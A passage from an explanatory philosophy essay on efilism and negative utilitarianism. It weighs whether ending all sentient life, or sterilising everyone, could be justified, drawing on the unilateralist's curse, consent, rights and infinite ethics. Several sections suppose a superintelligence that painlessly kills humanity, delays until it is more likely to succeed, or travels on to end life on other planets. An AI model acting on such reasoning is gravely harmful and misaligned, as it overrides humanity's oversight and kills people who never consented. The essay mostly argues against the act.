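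The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* applies this reasoning to people who want to settle space, which it says could spread suffering on a vast scale. It suggests that people who want to reduce suffering accept settlement in return for promises, such as not taking wildlife to other planets. It cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The most successful strategies were never the first to cheat, although they did retaliate. The paper also warns that although nearly everyone wants to prevent suffering, the public might come to despise that aim if a few people pursued it aggressively, much as the Unabomber's attacks made critics of technology look bad. Something like this happened on a small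 scale after the Palm Springs bombing, when Reddit closed its efilism forum.

Another Center on Long-Term Risk publication, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, goes further and says that people with suffering-focused values should cooperate closely with people who work to prevent extinction, even if they do not think survival is good.

These are good reasons for a minority with little power, but they are weaker for an agent that could end all life. In Axelrod's tournaments, a player who cheats has to face the same opponent again. If an attempt to end all life succeeds, nobody is left to retaliate. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself observes that powerful agents gain little from caring about weak ones unless social pressure makes them do so. A minimiser who cooperates only for tactical reasons would stop when cooperation no longer helped.

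### What would similar agents elsewhere do?

Knutsson mentions an argument for cooperation that might apply even to an agent with nothing to fear from anybody on Earth. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts the argument with two people who think almost exactly alike and play a prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms. Neither can influence the other, but if one decides to cooperate, this is strong evidence that the other will too, because both are reasoning in the same way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality".

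If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason like a given suffering minimiser but have different values. Ending all life on Earth against everyone's wishes should make the minimiser think it slightly more likely that similar agents elsewhere also impose their values by force. One of those agents might be a classical utilitarian who replaces a planet's inhabitants with a larger population that is happier in total but also suffers more.

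The change in probability might be tiny, but there could be very many such agents. If 1 million agents each become 0.1 percentage points more likely to act this way, and each act adds 100 units of suffering, the expected increase is 100,000 units, far more than the 195 units saved on Earth.

Many philosophers would reject the first step. According to causal decision theories, an agent should consider only what an act would cause, and nothing done on Earth causes a distant stranger to behave better or worse. By acting, the minimiser would only learn something bad about the universe, and refusing to act to avoid learning it would not make it any less true.

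Even for someone who accepts the first step, it isn't clear which agents count as similar. If the minimiser's choice is evidence about everyone who is tempted to impose their values by force, that is bad news for the minimiser. If it is evidence only about other strong negative utilitarians, it suggests that they will end life on their planets too, which the minimiser would welcome. Knutsson's argument works only if the wider group matters more, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two agents on different planets are. Papers on the idea were still appearing in 2025, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject says that it is not a current priority for the organisation.

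### When the most mistaken person acts

Suppose several people each had the power to end all life, and each sincerely wanted to do what was best. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this would be dangerous even if none of them was unusually foolish. Because any one of them could act alone, the outcome would depend on the person who judged the act most favourably, who is also the person most likely to have overestimated its value.

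In their model, an act has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each agent has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty.

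Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The risk that one person will do what others have not is more serious when the act is irreversible, as ending all life would be.

They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the bias. They can do this by sharing information. Each agent can also assume that they are the most optimistic in the group and ask what the act is probably worth in that case. In one version of the model, an agent who shares the power with three others should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. The group can also decide together. In the example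 above, a majority vote among five agents would reduce the chance of going ahead with the harmful act from about 58% to about 3%.

An efilist might object that this works only if people's errors are random. If existence bias makes nearly everyone overestimate the value of life, a vote will repeat that mistake, and a lone dissenter may be right. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't, but many people are glad he did.

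But badly mistaken people also tend to think everyone else is biased, so this belief can't show which kind of dissenter someone is. Ellsberg's critics could also answer him afterwards, and the public could judge what he had revealed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote might have to include everyone the decision affects, not only those able to carry it out. For ending all sentient life, that would mean everybody, and animals couldn't take part.

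### Would a firm rule against killing help?

All this gives someone who wants to minimise suffering another reason to follow indirect utilitarianism and keep to a firm rule against killing instead of calculating the consequences each time.

The rule could work better than trusting individual calculations because people can misjudge the chance of failure. Imagine ten cases in which somebody believes that an attempt has a 1% chance of failing. The belief is correct in one case, but the true chance is 30% in the other nine. If they all trust their calculations, the average expected suffering is about 2,700 units, compared with 200 if they all follow the rule. The rule gives a worse result in the one case where the calculation was correct, but nobody can tell which case that is.

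Knutsson's objection to such rules still applies, because following a rule doesn't change which act is right. He also considers the suggestion that a willingness to kill everyone would show in someone's behaviour and make others trust them less. That would give a utilitarian a reason to get rid of the willingness. But he points out that both kinds of utilitarian can equally give this reason, so it doesn't help a critic who wants to use the elimination argument against only one of them.

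The rule's usefulness also depends on people misjudging their chances, deceiving themselves and needing others to trust them. An agent who could reliably recognise the one case in ten would lose 95 units by following the rule in that case, and a strong negative utilitarian would have no reason to accept that loss.

### An agent that could not fail

Torres considers a superintelligence that could end human life instantly, without pain or warning. Nobody would have time to fight back or despair. If it had a one in ten thousand chance of failing, the attempt would cause about 6 units of expected suffering, compared with 200 if life continued. The superintelligence would not need to bargain with people, and as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, sufficiently rational agents can correct for the danger of acting alone even if they can't communicate. Its power over Earth would leave only the argument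 about similar agents elsewhere unaffected, and that argument is the most disputed.

But a powerful agent would also need reliable knowledge. Suppose a superintelligence calculates that its chance of failure is 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that its whole picture of the situation is wrong, in which case it would fail half the time. Its real chance of failure is then about 2.6%, which in the original example would make the attempt worse than doing nothing. Errors of this kind would be hard to rule out before doing something that nobody has ever done.

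A minimiser might also decide to wait. If an attempt today had a 10% chance of failure, the expected suffering would be 1,005 units. If 40 units of suffering occurred while the minimiser became more capable, and its chance of failure fell to 1%, the expected total would be about 145, which is better than never making the attempt. So a minimiser that left everyone alone might only be waiting until it was more likely to succeed.

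The risk of war and failure is therefore a strong reason for any person or group today not to try to end sentient life, including those who think only suffering matters. But it doesn't refute the principle that an agent should do whatever leaves the least suffering. R. N. Smart's ruler had a weapon that was certain to work, so the risk of failure can't explain why using it would be wrong. Most people would object to the killing just as strongly if the chance of failure fell from 2% to zero, so the risk can't be their main reason.

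## Can ending lives without consent be justified?

Even with a weapon that can't fail and causes no pain, R. N. Smart's ruler would kill billions of people who haven't agreed to die. Whether this wrongs them depends partly on whether a painless death harms the person who dies, and partly on whether someone can be wronged without being harmed.

### What a painless death takes away

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "harm thesis" for the claim that death can harm the one who dies. According to the encyclopedia, Epicurus made what may be the most influential case against it. He held that everything good or bad for people lies in what they feel. Death hasn't happened to the living, and the dead feel nothing, so there is no time at which death harms anyone.

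Most philosophers who reject this accept the deprivation account, on which death is bad for people because they miss the good things they would have had by living. *Death's Distinctive Harm* describes a consensus around this view, although its supporters still disagree about who the victim is and when the harm happens. We measure how bad a death is by comparing the life the person had with the life they would otherwise have had. If a woman dies at forty who would have lived to eighty, with 10 units of good and 3 of bad in each extra year, she loses a net 280 units of good, even if she dies in her sleep.

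Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, agrees with Epicurus that there is no time when death harms you, but denies that this makes death harmless. He thinks Epicurus's own hedonism implies that death normally harms people. If pleasure makes a life good, eighty pleasant years are better for someone than forty, so dying at forty instead of eighty is worse for them.

An Epicurean can insist that a harm has to be felt. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but most people would say something terrible has happened to him. The example shows that people can suffer great losses without noticing them, but it isn't decisive about death, because the injured man still exists and a dead man doesn't.

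On the deprivation account, pressing the red button harms everyone whose remaining life would have been good on balance. If the 8 billion people now alive have forty years left on average, pressing it would take away 320 billion years of life. But the account doesn't imply that death harms everyone. McClure describes it as the view that dying is sometimes bad for us, and Handfield, in *A good exit*, calls death a net harm only if the person would otherwise have enjoyed enough benefits without excessive harms. An efilist who thinks that satisfaction is only relief from need can accept all of this and still say that the button takes away nothing worth having, so the remaining dispute is about whether life is good.

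Benatar's suggestion that annihilation is bad in itself seems to avoid this problem, because the button would then harm even people with grim futures. But everyone now alive will die anyway, and the button would prevent the annihilation of everyone who would have been born later. Someone who wanted as few annihilations as possible would therefore have a reason to press it. The view counts against the button only if annihilation is worse when it comes sooner, or if people have a right not to be annihilated by others. Rubio (2021) argues that neither deprivation accounts of death's harm nor accounts that treat the harm as intrinsic are adequate.

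The Epicurean view is the most favourable to pressing the button, but it makes the act harder to describe as merciful. If death can't be bad for people because they no longer exist, it can't be good for them either. An efilist might answer that death benefits a woman in chronic pain by sparing her future pain. But by the same reasoning, death harms a happy woman by depriving her of future pleasure, as the deprivation account claims.

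### Wronging people without harming them

An Epicurean can consistently object to the red button if it is possible to wrong someone without harming them. For example, a man might let himself into a stranger's flat, nap on the sofa and leave everything as he found it. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, but most people think the man had no right to be there. Similarly, it is for each person to decide whether to go on living, even if death would not harm them.

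On this view, people's right not to be killed doesn't depend on how well their lives are going, so an efilist can't justify killing them just by showing that their lives contain more bad than good. People can give up this right by consenting, and perhaps lose it by attacking someone, but most have done neither.

Followers of Immanuel Kant would object that the button fails to respect persons. Kant held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. It isn't obvious that the button uses anyone as a means. A kidnapper needs his victim in order to collect a ransom, whereas someone who presses the button would be just as satisfied if the people it kills had never existed. A better form of the objection is that pressing the button fails to treat people as ends. A person has aims of her own and can give reasons for them, but someone who presses the button treats her as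 a place where suffering might occur. Kant also distinguished things with a price, which something of equal value can replace, from persons, who have a dignity that nothing can replace. Killing people to reduce total suffering treats them as if they had a price.

Efilists can reply that a person in agony has dignity too, and that leaving her to suffer does not respect it. This is right, and it gives others a reason to help her, but it doesn't explain why anyone may kill someone else.

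Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold roughly that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. They usually compare people's objections one at a time, so a large number of small complaints can't outweigh a serious one. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies this theory to four possible objections to human extinction. Two are that millions of people would never be born and that the civilisation rational beings have built would be lost. The other two are that people alive at the time might be hurt or killed, or might be traumatised by what was happening.

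She concludes that only the objections on behalf of people already alive count. This fits the contractualist idea that objections must belong to particular people. Someone who is never born can't object, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person. Torres therefore classes contractualism as an equivalence view, on which a freely chosen extinction that harmed nobody wouldn't be wrong.

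The red button causes no pain or trauma, but it kills, so anyone who wants to live could reasonably reject a principle that allowed someone to press it. They could reject it even if they weren't sure death would harm them, because people have good reason to want control over whether their lives continue.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns that possible future people might have claims too. If they do, contractualists could also object to the button on behalf of the happy people it would prevent from being born. But possible people whose lives would be miserable might then have a claim not to be born, and an efilist could use that claim to defend the button.

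### Making everyone infertile

The blue button kills nobody, so the objections to cutting lives short don't apply. It still interferes with people's bodies and takes away their choice about having children. The founding statute of the International Criminal Court lists enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity, and the crime doesn't depend on whether the operation causes pain.

Infertility can also frustrate some of people's deepest hopes. Handfield discusses a suggestion by the philosopher James Lenman that our dismay at the thought of imminent extinction is like that of someone who has planned on having children and learns that they can't. The blue button would cause both kinds of disappointment, because people would lose the children they wanted and anyone who might have carried on their work.

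Some generation has to be the last, and an efilist might say it may as well be this one. Handfield points out that delaying extinction would benefit the people who would otherwise have been last. The later generation that became the last instead would suffer the same loss, but its members wouldn't have existed without the delay, so the delay doesn't make them worse off. Considerations about who is better or worse off therefore always favour delay.

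Handfield thinks there are other considerations too. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the human species, and that our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their attachment to their own projects and families. But he has in mind people who choose to make a great sacrifice by having no descendants. An outsider who sterilised them would be forcing that sacrifice on them.

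Efilists can answer the objection about consent better when defending preventing people from having children than when defending killing. People who want to go on living are asking to be left alone, whereas people who want children are asking to create someone else, who will suffer. We take a drunk driver's car keys without his consent because he might hurt others. If having a child seriously wrongs that child, preventing people from having children might be justified in the same way.

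### Nobody agreed to be born

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin makes the best-known argument that creating a person requires consent, which that person can't give, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She distinguishes between harming someone without consent to save them from something worse and harming them to give them an extra benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a wreck. But a rich man may not drop gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane to people on a neighbouring island if he can't communicate with them and might injure them. In her example, a cube breaks a man's arm. The man may end up better off overall and even be glad of the money, but he still has a complaint because he wasn't in danger and hadn't consented.

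Having a child looks more like dropping the gold. A child who is never conceived isn't in danger, so creating it doesn't save it from anything. Life's harms can be very serious, and nobody can escape them without great sacrifice. Parents also can't appeal to what this child would have wanted, because they know nothing about its wishes or attitude to risk.

An efilist can turn the objection about consent into a strong argument for the red button. People who object that nobody has consented to the button still accept births, which nobody consents to either. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people were all born, there would be 62,500 births without consent for every person the button would have killed. The efilist can then argue that anyone who really cared about consent would press it.

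Shiffrin thinks procreation is morally problematic, and she uses the argument to support holding parents responsible for the burdens they impose, but she doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong. Her distinction counts against the button. Killing someone who has a good life and wants to keep it doesn't save her from anything worse, so it isn't like breaking someone's arm to rescue them. Killing people who face extreme suffering might count as a rescue, but the button kills everyone else as well.

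Consent that nobody can give also differs from consent that people refuse. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because there is no way to ask, but not on a patient who has said no. Before conception there is nobody to ask, but the people the button would kill could all be asked, and someone who presses it without warning avoids hearing their answer. As Benatar stresses, killing someone also leaves a victim, whereas not creating a person doesn't. If Shiffrin is right that having children needs a justification it usually lacks, people have a reason not to have them, but not a reason to kill children who already exist.

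A harder problem is that if violations of consent are so bad, it can seem odd to refuse to commit one that would prevent 62,500. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong rights, answered that rights limit what each of us may do to others, and aren't harms we should minimize. A surgeon may not kill one patient for his organs even to stop five murders elsewhere. Otherwise, the patient's right would protect him only when killing him wouldn't reduce the total number of killings. Many philosophers still find it puzzling that a person should refuse to commit one wrong to prevent several of the same kind. But ordinary murder raises the same puzzle, and few people respond by giving up the patient's right.

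### The victims who never agreed to pay

Even if happiness can compensate for suffering within one person's life, efilists may doubt that one person's happiness can compensate for another's agony. If one life in a million consists mostly of unbearable suffering, about 8,000 people alive today have such a life, and so would 500 million of the future people in Sagan's estimate. None of them agreed to suffer so that others could enjoy their lives.

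Philosophers usually raise this kind of objection against utilitarians, who let large benefits for many people outweigh a terrible loss for one. Efilists can raise it against everyone who wants the world to continue. It should especially trouble contractualists. They don't add up the complaints of contented people, so they have to compare one person's painless death with, say, another's thirty years of torture, and the torture victim's complaint may well be stronger. If only the size of each complaint mattered, contractualists might have to approve of pressing the button.

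Part of the answer is that most victims of extreme suffering don't make anyone else happier by suffering. A child's agonising illness, for example, doesn't make other children happier, and killing her neighbours would do nothing for her that treating her wouldn't. Where some people do profit from others' suffering, as with forced labour or caged hens, the obvious solution is to stop the practice.

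Contractualists can also say that people have different complaints against someone who kills them and someone who fails to help them. The sick child can demand a great deal of help, perhaps far more than anyone now gives, but that doesn't mean she can demand the lives of people who did nothing to her. This reply works only if killing is morally worse than letting someone suffer, which most people believe but negative utilitarians deny.

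It is less effective against the blue button, which would prevent births. If people go on having children, some of those children will live in agony and have a real complaint against whoever created them. If Finneron-Burns is right that preventing births isn't an admissible objection, the happy children who would never be born have no complaint against the button. Infertility is a serious loss for would-be parents, but a lifetime of agony is worse. A contractualist can reply that each child had only a tiny chance of such a life, and that we let people put others' lives at small risk by driving or keeping dogs. But if millions of children are born, some will almost certainly live in agony. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a policy by each person's chances beforehand or by what happens to the unluckiest. The second approach gives the efilist a serious argument for preventing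 births.

### Can anyone speak for animals?

Efilists argue that consent can't be a reason to leave animals alone, because animals can neither agree nor refuse. A deer can't consent to being sterilised or to starving in winter, so people have to choose for it whether or not they intervene.

When a being can't decide for itself, we normally ask what is in its interests. A vet may put down a dog in agony that can't recover, but she has no reason to kill a healthy dog just because it can't consent. The deprivation account explains the difference, because death would deprive the healthy dog of good years. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks the harm of death also depends on how closely an animal's mind is connected to its future through things like memory and expectation. On his view, death harms a fish less than it harms a person, even if each would have had an equally pleasant future.

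This makes painless killing easier to justify for some animals than for people. A newly hatched cod that will die painfully within the hour has almost nothing to lose, assuming it can feel anything, while an elephant with decades ahead of it and a calf to raise has a lot. The red button would kill both, along with every well-fed pet, so an efilist can't justify pressing it by pointing to the cod.

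Sterilising animals is less objectionable than sterilising people, because animals don't plan families or form views about who should control their bodies. The efilist argument is strongest for species in which nearly all the young die soon after hatching. If those young are sentient, and preventing their births would make nobody else suffer, it is hard to say who would be wronged.

### Could the stakes be high enough?

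Many people who believe in rights think those rights have limits. They would not kill one innocent person to save five, but they might do it to save a million. Nozick left open whether rights could be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror". An efilist can argue that nothing is more horrific than all the suffering still to come, and that if saving a million lives can justify one killing, the only remaining question is how much suffering would have to be prevented to justify killing 8 billion people.

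A threshold might permit killing a person only if this spares at least 1,000 others something as bad as death. To justify killing 8 billion people, the button would then have to spare 8 trillion. If 500 trillion more people would otherwise be born, only 1.6% of them would need to have lives that terrible. People who believe in thresholds therefore can't dismiss the efilist's point by saying the numbers would never be large enough.

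But they normally allow someone to override a right only if nothing less serious would work. The blue button would prevent the same 500 trillion births without killing anyone, so the suffering of future people could justify sterilisation at most. The red button's only extra advantage is that it ends the suffering of beings who already exist. If every being that suffers has a right not to be killed, this advantage can't reach the threshold of 1,000 to one, because the button kills everyone it helps and so can never help more beings than it kills.

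An efilist might try to reach the threshold by saying that animals can suffer but have no right to life. Mogensen cites an estimate that there are more than a million ants for every human, and there are many other animals. But ending the suffering of wild animals doesn't require killing people, so this couldn't justify a button that does both.

If the red button were the only one available, this answer would fail. Someone who believes in thresholds could still say that thresholds are meant to protect people from disaster, as when the authorities flood one village to save a city downstream. The red button would leave no survivors, and the people it is supposed to benefit would never exist. It is doubtful that preventing someone's existence counts as protecting them. But a person who counts the suffering of future people in full, and accepts that enough of it can override any right, can't rule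 out the red button in every case. They could rule it out by treating the right not to be killed as absolute, but then they would also have to refuse to kill one person to save a billion.

### Overruling people for their own good

Someone who pressed the button might claim that people would agree if they understood their situation, but there is little sign that they agree now. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports surveys in which between 66% and 70% of participants in the United States and China said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and even they may not want to be killed, so their answers don't show that they would consent to someone pressing the button.

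A wiser agent might still think existence bias has misled nearly everybody. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill allowed that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him serves his own aims. If harm was possible but not certain, and the man understood the risk, Mill thought others should warn him and let him choose.

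Unlike Mill's passer-by, an agent with a red button has time to explain itself, and it wouldn't be helping people do what they were trying to do. If they have overlooked some of their suffering, the agent can tell them about it. Someone who hears this and still wants to finish a novel or watch her children grow up isn't necessarily mistaken, because she may care about those things more than the agent does.

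Knowing more than someone doesn't by itself give an agent authority over them, just as a surgeon's expertise doesn't entitle her to operate on a patient who refuses. People sometimes lose the ability to judge their own lives, and we sometimes protect them against their will. A severely depressed person may be certain that nothing good lies ahead and turn out to be wrong, which is one reason doctors intervene to keep such patients alive. Doctors can later ask the patient whether they did the right thing, but an agent that had ended all sentient life would have nobody to ask.

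Paternalism also couldn't justify killing everyone. It allows an agent to overrule people only for their own good, so the agent would have to show that death was better for each person it killed. If even one person's life was good and likely to stay that way, the agent would be killing that person for the sake of others.

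## Could suffering be ended for good in a vast or infinite universe?

An agent that overruled everyone and ended sentient life on Earth would still need the result to last. Philosophers often just assume that it would. In *Pessimism about the Future*, for example, an imaginary asteroid destroys all sentient life and releases gases that prevent it from evolving again. Someone actually trying to end all suffering couldn't assume that sentient life would never return, and Earth may not be the only inhabited planet.

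### Could sentient life evolve again?

Hartmann argued in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), excerpted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, that if people died out because they stopped having children, the world would be much as it was just before the first human. He thought a similar creature would sooner or later appear, and "the whole misery would begin over again".

Hartmann therefore wanted the whole universe to end, not just humankind. He believed that a single unconscious will keeps everything in existence, and that the universe would vanish if most of this will stopped willing. For people to bring this about, human minds would have to contain most of the will in the universe. People would also have to feel deeply that existence is misery and be able to communicate well enough to decide together.

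No known physics gives minds this power over matter, but his objection to human extinction doesn't depend on it. Knutsson cites a 1963 version by the philosophers H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins that applies to all sentient beings. Even if all of them on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again.

Evolution would have plenty of time before the Sun, which gets brighter as it ages, kills Earth's plants. A warmer climate may make rainwater react faster with rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. But if this process depends only weakly on temperature, carbon dioxide will last longer and plants will eventually die of heat.

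A 1982 estimate gave photosynthesis another 100 million years, and a 1992 estimate gave it 900 million. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) raised the figure for land plants to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model to study two extreme cases. If falling carbon dioxide keeps the temperature constant, the gas reaches the usual lower limit for plants such as maize after 1.35 billion years. Cacti and some water plants might survive for 1.84 billion years, though this figure rests on a tentative guess about how little carbon dioxide they need. If carbon dioxide stays constant instead, most land plants die of heat after 1.68 billion years and the rest after 1.87 billion.

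Whether sentient life could return in that time depends on what survived. The first animals appeared roughly 600 million years ago, so the whole history of animals could fit into the remaining time two or three times over. If an attempt removed only beings that can feel and left sponges, plants and microbes, new sentient animals might well evolve. If nothing survived, life would have to start again from nonliving matter. The first animals appeared about 3 billion years after the first microbes, which is longer than plants have left. Going by this one example, a completely lifeless Earth would probably stay free of suffering, which is why Huertas García's worry about sparing bacteria makes sense.

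Intelligence would be more likely to evolve again on Earth, and to have evolved elsewhere, if it required fewer "hard steps", or very unlikely evolutionary transitions. The 2024 paper suggests that a longer future for plants may mean it required fewer than scientists had estimated. In a crude model, if n hard steps all happen in time, the last one comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the planet's habitable lifetime before the end. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If Earth will stay habitable for another 1 billion years, that is 1/5.5 of the total, which suggests four or five hard steps. If it will stay habitable for another 1.86 billion, the estimate falls to two or three.

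### Suffering out of reach

Nobody has found life on another planet. Hartmann thought that few stars could support it, and that two advanced species were very unlikely to exist at the same time. His plan depended on this because it required most of the will in the universe to be in human minds. Astronomers have since found far more stars, but they still don't know how many have inhabited planets.

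If there are many inhabited planets, most of them are out of reach. The expansion of space is speeding up. If it continues to do so, as standard cosmology assumes, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 or 17 billion light years away. Astronomers can see light from matter that is now about 46 billion light years away, so the reachable region is only about a twentieth of the volume they can observe. If inhabited planets are spread evenly through that volume, about 19 out of 20 are already beyond the reach of any agent on Earth, however powerful.

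Past suffering cannot be prevented either. As Bergström pointed out, this makes no difference to what anyone should do now, but it means that nobody can bring about a history without suffering. An agent could at most prevent all further suffering.

### A reason to stay

If sentient life could evolve again on Earth, an agent that wanted to prevent this would have a reason to stay and keep watch, perhaps for more than a billion years. If there are suffering beings on other planets within reach, the agent would also have a reason to look for them. So someone who cares only about suffering might want a civilisation to survive because it could watch over Earth and help beings elsewhere.

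Knutsson lists several ways this could work. People might one day reduce suffering in other parts of the universe. They might also spread through space and cause less suffering there than another spacefaring species would have. If people died out, a new civilisation might eventually develop on Earth and colonise space, and nobody knows whether it would do better or worse than humans.

In the earlier example, ending life on Earth prevented 195 units of suffering. Suppose that planets within reach will otherwise contain 1 million units, and that if people survive, there is a 1% chance they will one day prevent a tenth of it. Their survival would then prevent an expected 1,000 units, far more than 195, so a strong negative utilitarian would have to keep civilisation going.

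But people might also spread suffering through space. If there is a 1% chance that they will add 100,000 units this way, the expected harm is 1,000 units, which cancels the expected benefit. Ending life on Earth is then better by 195 units again. Nobody knows either probability, so two people who agree completely about morality could reach opposite conclusions because they guess differently.

When so much is uncertain, there is reason to learn more before doing anything irreversible. A civilisation that survives can still reconsider colonising space, but extinction would permanently end its ability to help. Delay also has risks, because settlers who left for distant stars in the meantime would be hard to call back.

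The argument is also a weaker reason to keep humans alive than it seems. It supports preserving whoever can prevent suffering elsewhere, and that might not be humans. A superintelligence that felt nothing could end life on Earth and then travel to other planets by itself. It might end the lives it found there too, since that might be the surest way to prevent suffering. The argument supports keeping humans alive only while they are needed for this work, or while their survival makes it more likely to succeed.

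### When the total is infinite

The totals so far have been finite, even when very large, but cosmologists don't know whether the universe is finite. Their measurements are consistent with either an infinite universe or a finite one much larger than the part we can see.

Suppose the universe contains infinitely many places, each with one unit of suffering. If an agent removes a million units, infinitely many places still have one unit each, so the total is still infinite. The total is also infinite if the agent adds a million units. A theory that only compares totals is therefore indifferent between the two acts.

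The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis". He points out that such a theory would be indifferent between causing a genocide and preventing one, which he regards as absurd. Vinding discusses the problem in the essay *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism*.

For a strong negative utilitarian, every act would then be right, because none would leave less suffering than any other. Nobody would have a duty to press the red button, to refrain from pressing it, or to refrain from torture.

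Classical utilitarians are no better off, because they have to subtract infinite suffering from infinite happiness, and the result has no definite value. If each unit of suffering is paired with one unit of happiness, the two seem to cancel out, but if each is paired with two units of happiness, which is also possible because neither runs out, there seems to be more happiness. Classical utilitarians therefore can't even say that all acts are equally good, because they have no totals to compare.

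Believing that the universe is finite doesn't solve the problem for anyone who compares expected totals. As Vinding explains, multiplying an infinite amount by any probability above zero gives an infinite amount. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the universe contains infinite suffering therefore makes the expected total infinite, whatever anyone does.

### Counting over larger and larger regions

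One way to repair these theories is to compare outcomes within a sphere around the agent, and then within larger and larger spheres. The first sphere includes every place the act affects. For each sphere, we calculate the difference between the suffering inside it if the agent acts and if the agent doesn't. One outcome is better than another if, in every sphere beyond some size, it contains less suffering by at least some fixed amount.

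| Places inside the region | Suffering if the agent does nothing | Suffering if the agent removes a million units | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000,000,000 | 999,999,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

As the region grows, the million units become a smaller share of all the suffering in it, but the difference the act makes is always exactly 1 million units. The act therefore makes things better by that amount, which matches what most people would think before considering infinity.

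Vinding reaches a similar result by counting only what an act changes. He imagines an act that creates a new universe containing infinite suffering. If nothing else exists, the act raises the total from zero to infinity. If an identical universe already exists, the total is already infinite and stays the same. Judged by totals, the act would be a catastrophe in the first case and make no difference in the second, although it creates the same suffering in both. Vinding finds it much more plausible that the two acts are equally bad.

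Bostrom objects that, on this approach, people sometimes ought to do things they know won't change the total value of the world. Vinding replies by imagining an Earth where people have always existed and have committed infinitely many genocides, but where the universe will end peacefully in a hundred years. Vinding argues that if its inhabitants ignored the past, which they can't change, and tried to prevent more genocides, nobody would think their moral theory was flawed. On this view, infinite suffering in distant galaxies is no more relevant to what people on Earth should do.

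This is a good reply, and comparing growing regions shows how to make it precise. The first problem with this method is that it makes the location of suffering matter. Suppose an endless line of planets is numbered outwards from Earth, with one suffering being on each. If every being moves to the planet with double its number (from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 6, and so on), the number of suffering beings on the first 1,000 planets falls from 1,000 to 500. The apparent improvement grows with the number of planets counted, but every being suffers exactly as much as before. This is awkward for utilitarians, who think that where someone suffers shouldn't matter.

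Another drawback is that some acts can't be compared at all. Suppose an act adds one unit of suffering on the nearest planet, removes two on the next, adds two on the one after that, and so on forever. As the region grows, the act makes things worse by one unit, then better by one, then worse by one again. The difference never settles, so the method can't be used to determine whether the act makes things better or worse overall.

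Neither problem arises when an act affects only a finite number of places, because the difference is then the same however the region grows. The expansion of space helps because it limits how far the effects of anything done on Earth can spread, but it doesn't limit how long they can last. If an act could have effects forever, or if the choices of infinitely many similar agents also counted, the difference might be infinite or undefined.

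The repair also brings back the original disagreement about Earth. In the earlier example, ending all sentient life on Earth reduces suffering by 195 units in any large enough region, so a strong negative utilitarian would still favour it. It reduces happiness minus suffering by 805 units, so a classical utilitarian would oppose it if nobody could be replaced. Both theories need the repair and neither can justify it more easily, so an infinite universe is no reason to prefer one to the other.

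### Very small chances of infinite effects

Even if we count only what an act changes, any chance that it will prevent infinite suffering gives it an infinite expected benefit, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Someone might then have to neglect a child in pain to perform a strange ritual with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing infinite agony somewhere else.

Bostrom doubts that the ritual's chance of causing infinite agony cancels out its chance of preventing it. The two would have to cancel perfectly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond", and he thinks it would be almost miraculous if they always did. If one chance were even slightly greater, that difference would determine whether to perform the ritual.

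Vinding doubts that people's estimates mean anything at the nineteenth decimal place and thinks it is reasonable to ignore probabilities that small. He also suggests limiting the influence of expected-value calculations on decisions, perhaps by giving them 40% of the seats in an imaginary parliament.

Ignoring small probabilities is sensible in everyday life but difficult to turn into a rule. Suppose an agent ignores every risk below one in a million, and faces a million separate risks of one in two million each. It ignores them all, although there is about a 39% chance that at least one disaster will happen. Any cut-off would have to apply to combined risks, and it is often unclear which risks to combine. Still, without some limit, an agent would let its most far-fetched guess outweigh everything it knew.

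### New universes

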